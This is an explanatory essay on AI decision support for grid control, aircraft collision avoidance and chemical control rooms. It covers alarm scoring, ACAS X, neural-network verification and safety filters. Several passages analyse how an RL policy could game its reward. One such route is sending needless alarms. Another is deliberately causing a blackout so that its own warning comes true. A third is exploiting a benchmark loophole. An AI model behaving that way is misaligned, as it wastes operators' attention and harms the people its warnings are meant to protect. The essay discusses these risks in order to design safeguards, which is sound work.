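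alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((m − 35) / 25)²) × F

In one December scenario, the runner-up's agent sent an alarm 40 minutes before it failed and scored 64. The squared version gives 100 × (1 − 0.04) = 96, and two thirds of that is 64. The printed formula gives 80, or about 53 after the region factor. The other scores below 100 fit the squared version as well, with a region factor of two thirds:

| Minutes before failure | Printed formula × 2/3 | Squared formula × 2/3 | Published score |
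|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The simulator's default region factor is one half, so the competition must have used its own setting. The journal version of the paper, published a year later (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022), still has the linear formula. Anyone who trained an agent on that formula would penalize small timing errors much more than the competition did.

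Alarms exactly 10 minutes before a failure scored −200 in the competition, although the paper's window seems to include them. The timing score at 10 minutes is zero, and the code treats a zero timing score as no useful alarm. With five-minute steps, the actual window therefore ran from 15 to 55 minutes.

### What the best agents managed

The two leading agents each survived 16 of the 24 test scenarios. The winner gave a useful warning before 5 of its 8 failures and the runner-up before 4 of its 8. Alarms sent at random at the winner's rate of about 0.63 a day would have given a useful warning before only about 2 percent of failures.

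Their alarms were much worse at locating the trouble. Only one of the nine useful warnings has a score consistent with full credit for naming the right region. The other eight may have named the wrong region or more than one region, since Grid2Op's code withholds full credit in both cases. Either way, the operator would not have known where to look. Picking one region at random would have been right about three times in nine. The scoring deducts only a third for either mistake, which seems lenient. If checking a region takes 15 minutes, an operator who gets 35 minutes' warning and checks the wrong region first has 20 minutes left.

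In six of the seven failures without a useful warning, an alarm came exactly 10 minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues report that such late alarms often came right after an attack on a high-voltage line. The alarms probably responded to the first overload, when automatic protection was already about to disconnect the overloaded line.

In the seventh, the budget kept the runner-up from sending a timely alarm. It had sent the last one it could 75 minutes before it failed, which was too early. Its budget was below 1, too low to send an alarm, for 10 percent of the time, or about 17 hours a week. The winner used its alarms more sparingly, and its budget was that low only 1.5 percent of the time. It survived the same evening with a sequence of four actions and still had an alarm left when it failed near the end of the week.

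Most alarms were not followed by a failure. The winner ran the grid for about 132 days at 0.63 alarms a day, so it sent about 83 alarms, of which five, or one in 17, were useful. For the runner-up, the proportion was about one in 26 by the same calculation. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, since the agent could have been in real difficulty and then recovered, but the operator would still have dropped other work to investigate.

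The competition used a formula in place of a human operator, so nobody actually dropped other work to respond to an alarm. Alarms had no effect on the simulated grid, and the agent continued until it failed or the week ended. The competition therefore tested whether agents could predict their own failures, but not whether a person with 35 minutes' notice could have prevented a blackout. The formula also applies the same penalty to every alarm, whether it comes on a quiet night or during another emergency. After a correct warning, a real operator may be too busy to deal with another one for hours.

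The leading agents did not use RL to decide when to send alarms. The winner used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the load on the lines, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and checked the best ones in simulation. If it found no sequence that would relieve an overload, it sent an alarm, unless it had sent one recently. The runner-up relied mostly on rules. Its learned model for estimating whether an alarm was appropriate improved its alarm score by only a few points.

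### Why a better agent is harder to warn about

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents, a passive one that never acted and an expert system that used a lot of simulation to find corrective actions. The first rule sent an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. Both agents failed in all 24 scenarios. The rule gave a useful warning in 14 of those scenarios with the passive agent and in 10 with the expert system.

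They then improved the rule so that it also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, and sent an alarm if the predicted overload was large enough and there had been no recent alarm. Useful warnings rose from 14 to 21 of 24 with the passive agent, but only from 10 to 13 with the expert. With so few scenarios, the original difference between the agents could easily be chance, but the difference under the improved rule is harder to attribute to chance.

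An alarm at every overload is less reliable with an expert agent than with a passive one. Suppose the grid has 100 serious overloads, and 80 of them would cause a blackout if nobody acted. With a passive agent, the alarm is correct 80 percent of the time. An expert agent that resolves 70 of those 80 leaves ten blackouts, so the same alarm is correct 10 percent of the time. The 90 false alarms also use up the attention budget, which may be empty when one of the ten real failures approaches. Because the expert could not resolve those ten, they are likely to be complicated and hard to recognise with a simple rule.

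The operator may still be better off with the expert agent. With the improved rule, the expert failed without a useful warning in 11 scenarios and the passive agent in 3, but the expert still causes fewer unannounced failures per month if it lasts more than about 3.7 times as long between failures. However, a company that replaces its agent with a better one has to test the warnings again, even if nobody has changed the alarm code, because the old alarm module may not work with the new agent.

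### What RL would learn from this score

Marot and colleagues suggest that learned alarms could do better than rules. In a direct setup, the state would be the line loads and the remaining budget, the actions would be to stay silent or to send an alarm for one of the three regions, and the reward would be the competition's alarm score. But this reward has several gaps that a well-trained policy would probably exploit.

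The only penalty for a false alarm is the budget it uses. An agent that survives the week gets its 100 points whether it sent no alarms or 13. The budget stops growing at 3, so an agent with a full budget loses any further recovery unless it sends an alarm. A good strategy under this score is to send an alarm at the riskiest-looking moment every 16 hours or so, even when the risk is tiny. The 2021 agents sent only about half as many alarms as the budget allowed, so more training on the same score could well make a policy send more useless alarms.

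Discounting makes this worse. An unnecessary alarm does harm later, when the agent needs the budget for a real one. The budget takes 192 steps to recover from an alarm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 192 steps away keeps only about 15 percent of its value, so the policy would give the operator's attention less weight than the budget formula implies.

The most worrying gap is that an agent can make its warning correct by causing the failure. Suppose it predicts that it will fail but can't predict when. An unannounced failure gives an alarm score of −200. If the agent instead sends an alarm for one region and then lets that region collapse 35 minutes later, it scores 100. Alarms count for 30 percent of the total, so the 300-point difference adds 90 points to it.

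The early blackout lowers the other part of the score, which runs from −100 to 100 according to slides by Marot (2022). This part counts for 70 percent of the total, so failing early to match a warning raises the total if it lowers this part by less than 90 / 0.7 ≈ 129 points. An agent that is sure to survive never gains by doing so, because survival already gives the full alarm score. But an agent that has an even chance of surviving the week, and would otherwise fail without warning, still gains on average by giving up that chance, as long as this part of its score falls by less than about 64 points.

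Marot and colleagues examined the failures of the two leading agents and saw no sign that they were deliberate. They call this reassuring for the competition's design, but it is weak evidence about RL. Those agents chose their grid actions to relieve overloads, and their alarm modules did not control the actions. Neither had been trained in a way that would reward deliberate failure.

The obvious safeguard is to first train the agent that runs the grid, then freeze it and train a separate alarm policy that has no control over the grid. The alarm policy can still waste the operator's attention, but it can't cause a blackout to make its own prediction come true. A later warning reward in Grid2Op partly addresses the remaining problem by judging alerts attack by attack. It deducts points for an alert before an attack that the agent goes on to survive, so false alarms now carry a penalty.

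### Limits that hold only on average

The attention budget is a limit on what a policy may do while it pursues its reward. The usual way to put such limits into RL is a constrained decision problem. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, use this form in a set of 39 grid-control tasks that they designed with grid companies. They assign a cost to unsafe combinations of state and action, and the policy has to

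maximise the expected total reward, while the expected total cost stays at or below a limit τ

Constraints are attractive because designers can state a limit on overloads instead of deciding how much money an overload is worth. An ordinary reward adds up terms for keeping the grid running, spare line capacity and expense, and designers have to choose a weight for each.

Many training methods then turn the constraint back into a penalty. They maximise

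expected reward − λ × (expected cost − τ)

where λ is a price for violations. Training raises this price while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under. Only the average matters, which is why such a cap could let the tank rupture once every hundred episodes. It can even make the more dangerous of two policies look safer. Suppose the cost is the number of five-minute steps with an overloaded line, and the limit is 10 a week. One policy has ten mild overloads every week and never causes a blackout. Its average is exactly 10, so it only just meets the limit. Another has none at all in 99 weeks out of 100. In the remaining week, it has 20 overloaded steps in quick succession and then blacks out the grid, which ends the scenario. Its average is 20 / 100 = 0.2, so by this measure it is fifty times safer.

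Designers can give the blackout a cost of its own. In this example, that cost would have to be more than 980 for one blackout in 100 weeks to exceed the limit. This would still allow one blackout in 10,000 weeks, and excluding that would require a cost about a hundred times higher. As long as the limit is above zero, no finite cost excludes blackouts altogether. A limit of zero excludes them in theory, but training may never include a blackout that rare.

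According to Marchesini and colleagues, limits that hold at every moment suit grids better than limits on an average, as they do process plants. An average limit of 1.5 alarms a day would allow 27 quiet days followed by an alarm flood of 42 in one evening. The attention budget does not allow this, because its cap of 3 applies at every step.

A strict cap is also dangerous, as the runner-up's unannounced failure shows. It blocks a real fourth alarm even if the first three were false. On a working grid, the cap should therefore apply only to the agent's predictions about itself. Alarms that report measured overloads have to stay outside the cap for the same reason that the tank's interlock has to stay outside the policy's control.

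### Grid assistants since the competition

Much of the later European work is part of AI4REALNET, a project that covers electricity, railways and air traffic control. It began in October 2023 and runs until March 2027, with a budget of about €4 million. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and plans for measuring operators' workload and trust. It also reports that an agent trained by imitation, or copying good decisions, outperformed agents trained by trial and error with deep RL.

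AINETUS, an open-source project that grew out of AI4REALNET, is meant to bring these tools to control rooms. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a set of slides for a February 2026 meeting, lists RL agents together with "alarm functions", which include a predictor of the agent's own failures. The idea is the same as in the 2021 competition, but the predictor is now a separate component. The slides give no results for it. According to *AINETUS*, the project's page at its host foundation, LF Energy, the software is at the early "sandbox" stage and focuses on relieving overloaded lines, with "smart alarm management" among the planned uses.

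Real operators have tested GridOptions, which uses optimisation rather than RL. It shows the operator a range of ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a high-voltage grid company.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who use the tool at the grid company TenneT. All eight completed 11 small tasks, some with help, and their trust in the tool averaged 69 out of 100. Three of them also rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero, but two of the three were selected because they had done especially well on the tasks, so these ratings are probably too favorable. As Viebahn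 and colleagues acknowledge, the tool never gave poor advice during the study, so the results can't show whether operators would notice a bad suggestion. The study also did not test warnings.

### Whether learning beats simulation

The strongest recent evidence on grid control comes from a program that needs no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry in the 2026 L2RPN challenge, which used the full 118-node grid. At each step, the program lists promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead assuming no further action, and takes the one with the best predicted result. If a line is already overloaded, the program also runs a check that looks 40 minutes ahead.

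The program completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test. In the team's own trials, it completed 706 of 764, while an agent that did nothing completed 152. The program had five minutes available, but 99 percent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took about ten seconds, so a trained policy's greater speed would be of little use here.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried learning in earlier versions. A learned component that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain. One that ranked the actions did no better than their handwritten ranking, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. These results cover only the models they tried, and the other leading entries may have used learning successfully. Still, the results fit Nian and colleagues' expectation that a policy trained in a simulator won't outperform a good planner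 that uses the same simulator. On a real grid, the planner's model would have errors too, and this benchmark doesn't show which approach would be affected more.

Part of the program's success comes from a quirk of the benchmark. The simulated opponent cancels an attack if one of its possible targets in that region is already out of service, so the program keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In the team's trials, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. Disconnecting a line does not prevent a storm, and on a real grid the trick would only remove spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this, and their program still completed 679 of 764 scenarios when it did not deliberately open those lines. They found the loophole by reading the rules, but an RL policy could find it by trial and error, and its designers might then mistake the high score for skill.

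The 2026 score gives 80 percent of the weight to operation, 20 percent to the use of renewable energy, and none to warnings. The program failed in only 19 of the final scenarios, but its score does not measure whether an operator would have had any warning of those failures.

The program could alert the operator when none of its simulated actions keeps the grid running for the next 40 minutes, much as the winner did in 2021. But the simulations leave out unexpected line losses, which often came just before the late alarms in the competition. To give 35 minutes' notice of a failure that starts with a sudden line loss, an agent has to send the alarm before the line is lost, when it can only warn that the grid is vulnerable, as the improved alarm rule did.

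With about one attack a day, the chance that one begins in any given 45 minutes is roughly 3 percent. Even if the agent is right that the next attack would cause a blackout, no attack would follow within 45 minutes of about 97 in 100 such warnings. These warnings can still be useful if the operator has an inexpensive precaution available, such as starting a reserve generator. But they should look different from an alarm that calls for immediate action, or the operator will learn to ignore both.

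## Collision warnings for pilots

Airliners already carry equipment that separates these two kinds of warning. A traffic alert warns pilots that another aircraft is close, so that they can look for it and get ready. A resolution advisory gives them a manoeuvre to fly, such as descending at 1,500 feet per minute or faster, and takes priority over the air traffic controller's instructions. The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), selects advisories with a large set of if-then rules. Its successor for airliners, part of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, selects from the same advisories using a policy that engineers optimised against a model of how encounters between aircraft unfold.

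Engineers supplied the probabilities of what aircraft and pilots do next, and dynamic programming computed the best advisory for each situation, so this policy was not learned. Descriptions of the system are often unclear about this. For example, *ACAS X*, a web page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, attributes the alerts to machine learning.

ACAS X is still the certified system most similar to a learned adviser. It maximises a reward and recommends a step to a person in an emergency, and its logic is a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the next standard on September 20, 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), Katz, Moss and colleagues list the standard DO-385A and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order TSO-C219 as the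 current documents for the airliner version, ACAS Xa. Researchers have also trained collision avoidance systems by RL, as in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022), but Katz, Moss and colleagues consider such methods often brittle.

Real flights would provide too few collisions to learn from. Jet airliners collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, and they fly some 75 million hours a year, which works out to about one collision every nine years.

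### Filling the table

For vertical advisories, the state has five parts: the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they are dangerously close horizontally. That time is the only information about their horizontal motion, which a climb or descent hardly affects. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one.

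The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach, where the penalties are known, and works backwards. A simplified example with invented numbers shows two steps. Suppose the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 8 for each step with an advisory. In a step without an advisory, our aircraft has a 90 percent chance of keeping its altitude, a 5 percent chance of drifting up 200 feet and a 5 percent chance of drifting down 200 feet. If the system advises a climb, the pilot has a 70 percent chance of responding within the step, in which case the aircraft rises 200 feet. Otherwise it stays level.

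With one step left, the expected costs are:

Same altitude, no advisory: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Same altitude, climb: 8 + 0.3 × 100 = 38

200 feet above, no advisory: 0.05 × 100 = 5

200 feet above, climb: 8

The best choices are to advise a climb at the same altitude (38) and to stay silent 200 feet above (5). By symmetry, the best cost 200 feet below is also 5. These results now serve as the costs of what comes next when two steps are left:

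Same altitude, no advisory: 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 5 = 34.7

Same altitude, climb: 8 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 38 = 22.9

200 feet above, no advisory: 0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 38 = 6.4

200 feet above, climb: 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.5

So the system should advise the climb at once if the aircraft are at the same altitude. This lowers the penalty from 38 to 22.9 because a pilot who misses the first step has a second chance to climb.

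The real problem may need 10 million states. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that a desktop computer filled the table in about ten minutes and that the table took up about 300 megabytes. Choosing the costs took much longer. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe 15 months of running simulations, looking at the results and adjusting the logic.

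In flight, the system looks up the table once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each action's cost over several possible states, weighted by their probability. If the two altitudes in the example are equally likely with two steps left, the average cost is (34.7 + 6.4) / 2 ≈ 20.6 for silence and (22.9 + 9.5) / 2 = 16.2 for a climb, so the system advises the climb.

The optimisation also showed that waiting is often the best action when the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. Either aircraft may end up above the other, so an early advisory could send the pilot the wrong way and then need reversing.

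### Pilots who respond late or not at all

TCAS assumes that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds. When Kochenderfer and colleagues built a five-second delay into a simplified version of ACAS X, the resulting policy gave no advisory in the last five seconds before a collision, because under its model no pilot could respond in time.

The ACAS X model treats a pilot's response delay as random. Each second, a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond. If that chance were 20 percent, the average delay would be five seconds, but about 11 percent of pilots would still not have responded after ten. The optimisation has to allow for slow pilots as well as quick ones.

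It can still be wrong about how many slow pilots there are. In the worked example, an aircraft that starts at the same altitude with two steps left has a 12.5 percent chance of colliding. If only 40 percent of pilots respond in each step, instead of the assumed 70 percent, the chance is 38 percent. The table would give the same advice in both cases, so inspecting it would not reveal the error.

A pilot may also do the opposite of what the advisory says. In 2002, as two aircraft converged over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other. The first crew descended because the controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one crew wasn't complying and reversing the other's advisory. TCAS was later modified for this specific situation.

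ACAS X needs no special rule to consider a reversal, because it measures both vertical speeds every second and its table includes reversals as an option, with a small added penalty. However, a random delay models only a pilot who complies late, not one who has decided to follow someone else's instructions. When both aircraft carry the equipment, one chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". If the first pilot then descends against the advisory, that message keeps steering the second aircraft down too, until the system reverses it.

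The state also doesn't include how much unnecessary alerts have reduced the crew's trust. The small penalty for issuing an advisory is a crude substitute, because it is the same for a crew that has never had a false alarm as for one that had three last week.

### The comparison with TCAS

The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the risk ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X.

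They describe this as a 47 percent reduction in collision risk, but in the same passage they claim that ACAS X "improves safety by 54%". The second figure seems to be a slip, because about 54 percent is the share of the risk that remains (0.0480 out of 0.0896).

They also report 40 percent fewer alerts overall. Their counts for separate kinds of encounter add up to a reduction of at most a third, so the 40 percent may come from a different set of encounters. The largest gain was for aircraft passing each other with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet, where advisories fell from 42,079 to 18,598. Such encounters are legal and routine, but they caused about half of all TCAS advisories in the United States.

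On approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X did worse, issuing 10,363 advisories against 7,580. Its developers had left these approaches out of the model because they are dangerous only if somebody makes a mistake. The policy therefore responded to an aircraft lining up with the next runway as it would to any other aircraft coming close. A computed policy can suffer from distribution shift as a learned one does, even when the optimisation is perfect.

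These figures come from the system's developers, who tested an early version with simulated pilots. Later tests, during the development of ACAS Xa, used real pilots, who flew 279 scripted encounters. ACAS Xa then operated on ordinary flights across the United States for nine months. This second trial showed that the traffic alerts still needed changes after years of simulation.

In adaptive stress testing, an RL program controls a simulated encounter and searches for the most likely ways to make the collision avoidance system fail. RL's tendency to exploit any gap, which makes it risky in a controller, helps it find these failures. But other failures may still exist after the search stops finding new ones.

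### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed systemic failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Collision alerting was the last safeguard, and it was limited on both aircraft. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory, because it does not issue them at such low altitudes. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting.

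Altitude limits exist because an instruction to descend is dangerous close to the ground and because alerts are most often unnecessary around airports. ACAS X also has a similar measure, a penalty added in flight that discourages descent advisories at low altitude. Even the best table can't help where another rule suppresses its output, so replacing the jet's TCAS would have made less difference if the new system had kept the old limits.

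The investigators therefore looked at the helicopter too. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a set of slides for the board's meeting, describes a simulation in which the helicopter carried ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft that is still in development. With the jet's altitude limits unchanged, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 50 percent, though nearly half the risk could remain.

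More informative traffic alerts might also have helped. The NTSB calculated that spoken alerts giving the other aircraft's direction, relative height and distance would have come 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. ACAS X does not announce these details, and the NTSB wants the FAA to add them. The NTSB has also criticised a bill in Congress for requiring only a study of whether lower altitude limits in ACAS Xa are feasible.

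TCAS remains mandatory despite the newer standard. The pilots' union ALPA reports in *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) that the investigators recommended moving new and existing aircraft to ACAS X.

### From a table to neural networks

Many uncrewed aircraft cannot climb as fast as an airliner, so their version, ACAS Xu, also advises turns. The turn advice depends on seven variables, including the distance, the direction and both speeds, and its table grew to over 2 gigabytes. The developers worried that this was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. An early prototype used 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Together they needed less than 3 megabytes.

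The networks learned from the table's entries, not by trial and error, but anyone approving them again faces the problem that a policy may behave differently at two nearby points. The networks had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot cover every input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements about all inputs within a given range.

Reluplex looks for a counterexample, an input that makes the network break the rule. Each of the network's 300 nodes passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we knew which nodes were passing their number on, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm could determine whether any input breaks the rule. But 300 nodes with two settings each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex leaves most of the nodes undecided and fixes one only when the search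 keeps getting stuck on it. If it rules out every possibility, no input breaks the rule.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties. Six held on every network tested. For example, the networks never advised "clear of conflict" for certain positions of an intruder directly ahead. Another property held on 41 networks, but the check ran out of time on four more. For one other property, the check ran out of time without giving a result.

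Two properties failed. The first, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated option when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 networks. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks tend to stay with their previous advisory. The second failure was a real fault. After a "weak left" advisory, with plenty of vertical separation, the network should either continue the weak left turn or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, and its output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. With so much vertical separation, the fault would probably have caused a needless manoeuvre rather than a collision.

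### What the proofs leave out

A property can be proven for a network and still have little practical value. One such property is described as covering an intruder directly ahead and approaching, but its formal definition covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. The aircraft close at over 1,900 feet per second and meet in less than a second. In that time, the sharpest turn available, 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft sideways by about 20 feet, which is too little for the network's advice to help.

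Sensor error is another gap, because a proof that the network answers correctly for the true position does not cover its answer for a slightly wrong one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked five arbitrary inputs and found that small changes could alter the advisory at two of them. This is not necessarily a fault, since any policy with more than one advisory has boundaries where the advice changes. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic, which its developers acknowledge falls short of a strict guarantee.

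Most importantly, these properties each concern a single piece of advice, while avoiding a collision takes a series of them, with the aircraft moving in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the series by working backwards, second by second, from every possible near collision to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance while following the networks' advice. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder flying in a straight line.

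They usually found a failure within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks' advice sent it back into that path. Without the advice, there would have been no near collision. A risk ratio can hide such cases because a system that prevents 100 near collisions and causes one still scores well.

Random testing would probably have missed many of these failures. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, they found on average 0.07 failures per 1.5 million runs. A test of that size would find no failures about 93 percent of the time.

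The researchers did obtain computer-checked proofs of safety for narrower conditions. One covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners cruise. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both apply to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid before passing them to the networks, and neither holds if the intruder turns.

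*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the same networks and the original ten properties, for a total of 186 checks. Each check has a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas some of the original checks took days. Faster checking is useful when somebody retrains a network, but the ten properties remain just as narrow.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks agree with the table in only about 57 to 70 percent of the states that call for a manoeuvre. Average accuracy hides this because most states need no manoeuvre. Some of the disagreements may be mild, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one, but they are concentrated where the advice matters. The paper proposes replacing the networks with decision diagrams, which compress the table by storing repeated parts only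 once.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a compromise in which the aircraft carries the networks together with selected entries from the table. A check module first tests whether each input falls in a stored region. If it does, the module returns the table's entry. Otherwise, it uses the network's output. The paper connects this design to AS6983, a forthcoming aviation standard for machine learning.

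Such a safety net can correct the networks' known departures from the table if the sensors place the aircraft in the right region, but it can't correct errors in the table itself. If the encounter model leaves out parallel approaches or assumes that pilots respond faster than they do, the safety net will exactly reproduce the table's resulting advice.

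## Recommended steps in a chemical control room

Unlike a pilot, who has seconds to follow a resolution advisory and no realistic way to check it, operators in a chemical control room often have minutes. They can compare a recommended step with the gauges and the written procedure before carrying it out, though they may not do so. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a decision support system and tested it on people running a simulated formaldehyde plant. The system recommends actions that the operator may accept or refuse, and it uses RL for part of its advice.

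### Three faults in a formaldehyde plant

The plant makes 10,000 kilograms an hour of a 30 percent formaldehyde solution by partly oxidising methanol with air. It has 80 alarms of different priorities, along with nuisance alarms that need no response. The operator has a support panel next to the plant displays, with the alarm list, a production graph and the written procedures. The panel also shows some participants the system's suggestions in a box.

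Two of the three test scenarios concern the methanol storage tank. Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid, and as the pump draws methanol out, more nitrogen has to flow in or the pressure falls. If it falls too far, the tank can implode, or air can get in and form a flammable mixture.

In scenario 1, the automatic control of the nitrogen flow fails, and the operator has to switch the valve to manual and set the flow. In scenario 2, the nitrogen supply itself fails. The backup takes two minutes to start, and in the meantime the operator has to slow the pump so that the pressure falls less quickly.

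Scenario 3 is harder. A cooling control fails in another part of the plant, and nobody can repair it from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment. Until the repair is done, the operator must keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms go off.

### How the system finds the fault

The main part of the system is an influence diagram, a probability model that also includes decisions and costs. It links plant measurements to possible faults, the operator's choices and accidents such as explosions. Most of its probabilities come from physical equations, so the diagram is not learned.

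To detect a fault, the diagram compares how often certain readings would occur together by coincidence with how often the model expects them together:

conflict = log (P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … / P(all the readings together))

A positive result means that the readings are less likely to occur together, according to the model, than if they were unrelated. In an invented example, automatic control is on 95 percent of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 3 percent of the time, mostly when automatic control is off. If the two readings were unrelated, automatic control would be on and the flow low 0.95 × 0.03 = 2.85 percent of the time. The model's probability for this combination is only 1 percent, so the conflict is log(2.85 / 1) ≈ 1.05.

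The system then checks whether a fault explains the conflict. Suppose a control failure is present 1 percent of the time and occurs together with both readings 0.9 percent of the time. Adding it to the list gives log(0.0285 / 0.9) ≈ −3.5, which is now negative, so the control failure resolves the conflict and the system reports it.

This method can find only faults that somebody has put into the model. For the tank, these are failures of the control and the nitrogen supply. If the flow gauge stuck at a low reading instead, the evidence would look the same, so the system would presumably diagnose a valve fault and recommend more nitrogen for a tank that already had enough.

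The system can need two attempts to diagnose even a fault that its model includes. In scenario 2, it first diagnoses a control failure, as in scenario 1. It identifies the failed supply and recommends the backup only when the flow is still low ten seconds later.

### From a range to a number

Once it has a diagnosis, the diagram predicts the pressure minute by minute for the next ten minutes under each possible decision. It multiplies the probability of each accident by its cost and recommends the decision with the lowest expected cost. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If an implosion costs the same, and with invented probabilities, the choice of nitrogen flow might look like this:

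| Flow (cubic metres an hour) | Chance of implosion | Chance of explosion | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4 | 6% | 0% | $60,000 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.5% | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| 7 to 10 | 0% | 3% | $30,000 |

The diagram's recommendation is a range because its tables divide every quantity into intervals. Narrower intervals would give more precise advice, but they would also make the tables grow quickly. A table that links three quantities has 1,000 entries if each quantity has ten intervals, and 8,000 if each has twenty.

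An RL agent therefore picks the exact number. There are three agents, for the nitrogen flow, the pump power and the reactor's cooling, and the diagram calls on one only when it has found the matching problem. Each agent is a neural network that receives the present and previous measurements and the latest actions. Its reward is

reward = −(|measurement 1 − target 1| + |measurement 2 − target 2| + …)

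so it earns the most by bringing the plant back to its targets quickly and keeping it there.

In scenario 1, automatic control is on but the flow is low, so the diagram diagnoses a control failure. It recommends switching to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The RL agent suggests 5.6, about 40 percent above the normal flow of roughly 4. Since 5.6 is within the range, the operator sees it along with the fault and its possible consequences. If the agent had suggested 8.2, the system would have discarded that number and shown only the range.

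The reward has no term for the operator's effort. This matters most in scenario 3, where the agent's recommended cooling temperature keeps rising and falling. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, describes this pattern as requiring constant and abrupt changes. A controller could make such changes easily, but an operator has to notice each new number and enter it while other alarms are sounding. A penalty for changes, like the one in the pump rig's reward, might have produced advice that scored slightly worse on the original reward but was much easier to follow.

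### What the range check can catch

The range check is a safety filter, which sits between a policy and the plant or operator and replaces any action outside permitted limits. Some filters substitute the nearest permitted value, which would turn 8.2 into 7. The range check withholds the number and lets the operator choose a value within the range. That seems sensible, because if the agent outputs 8.2, its assessment of the situation is probably wrong, and there is little reason to trust 7 either.

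This kind of filter limits the damage a neural network can do, even if nobody understands the network. If the range is right and the best flow is 5.6, the system cannot display a number that is off by more than 1.6.

If the range is wrong, however, the filter passes wrong values. Suppose an engineer enters the cost of an implosion as $50,000 instead of $1 million. The expected costs of the three ranges in the table above become $3,000, $5,250 and $30,000, so the diagram recommends a flow between 1.5 and 4. The filter would now accept a suggestion of 2 and reject the correct 5.6. In this case, the operator would be safer following the unfiltered RL agent.

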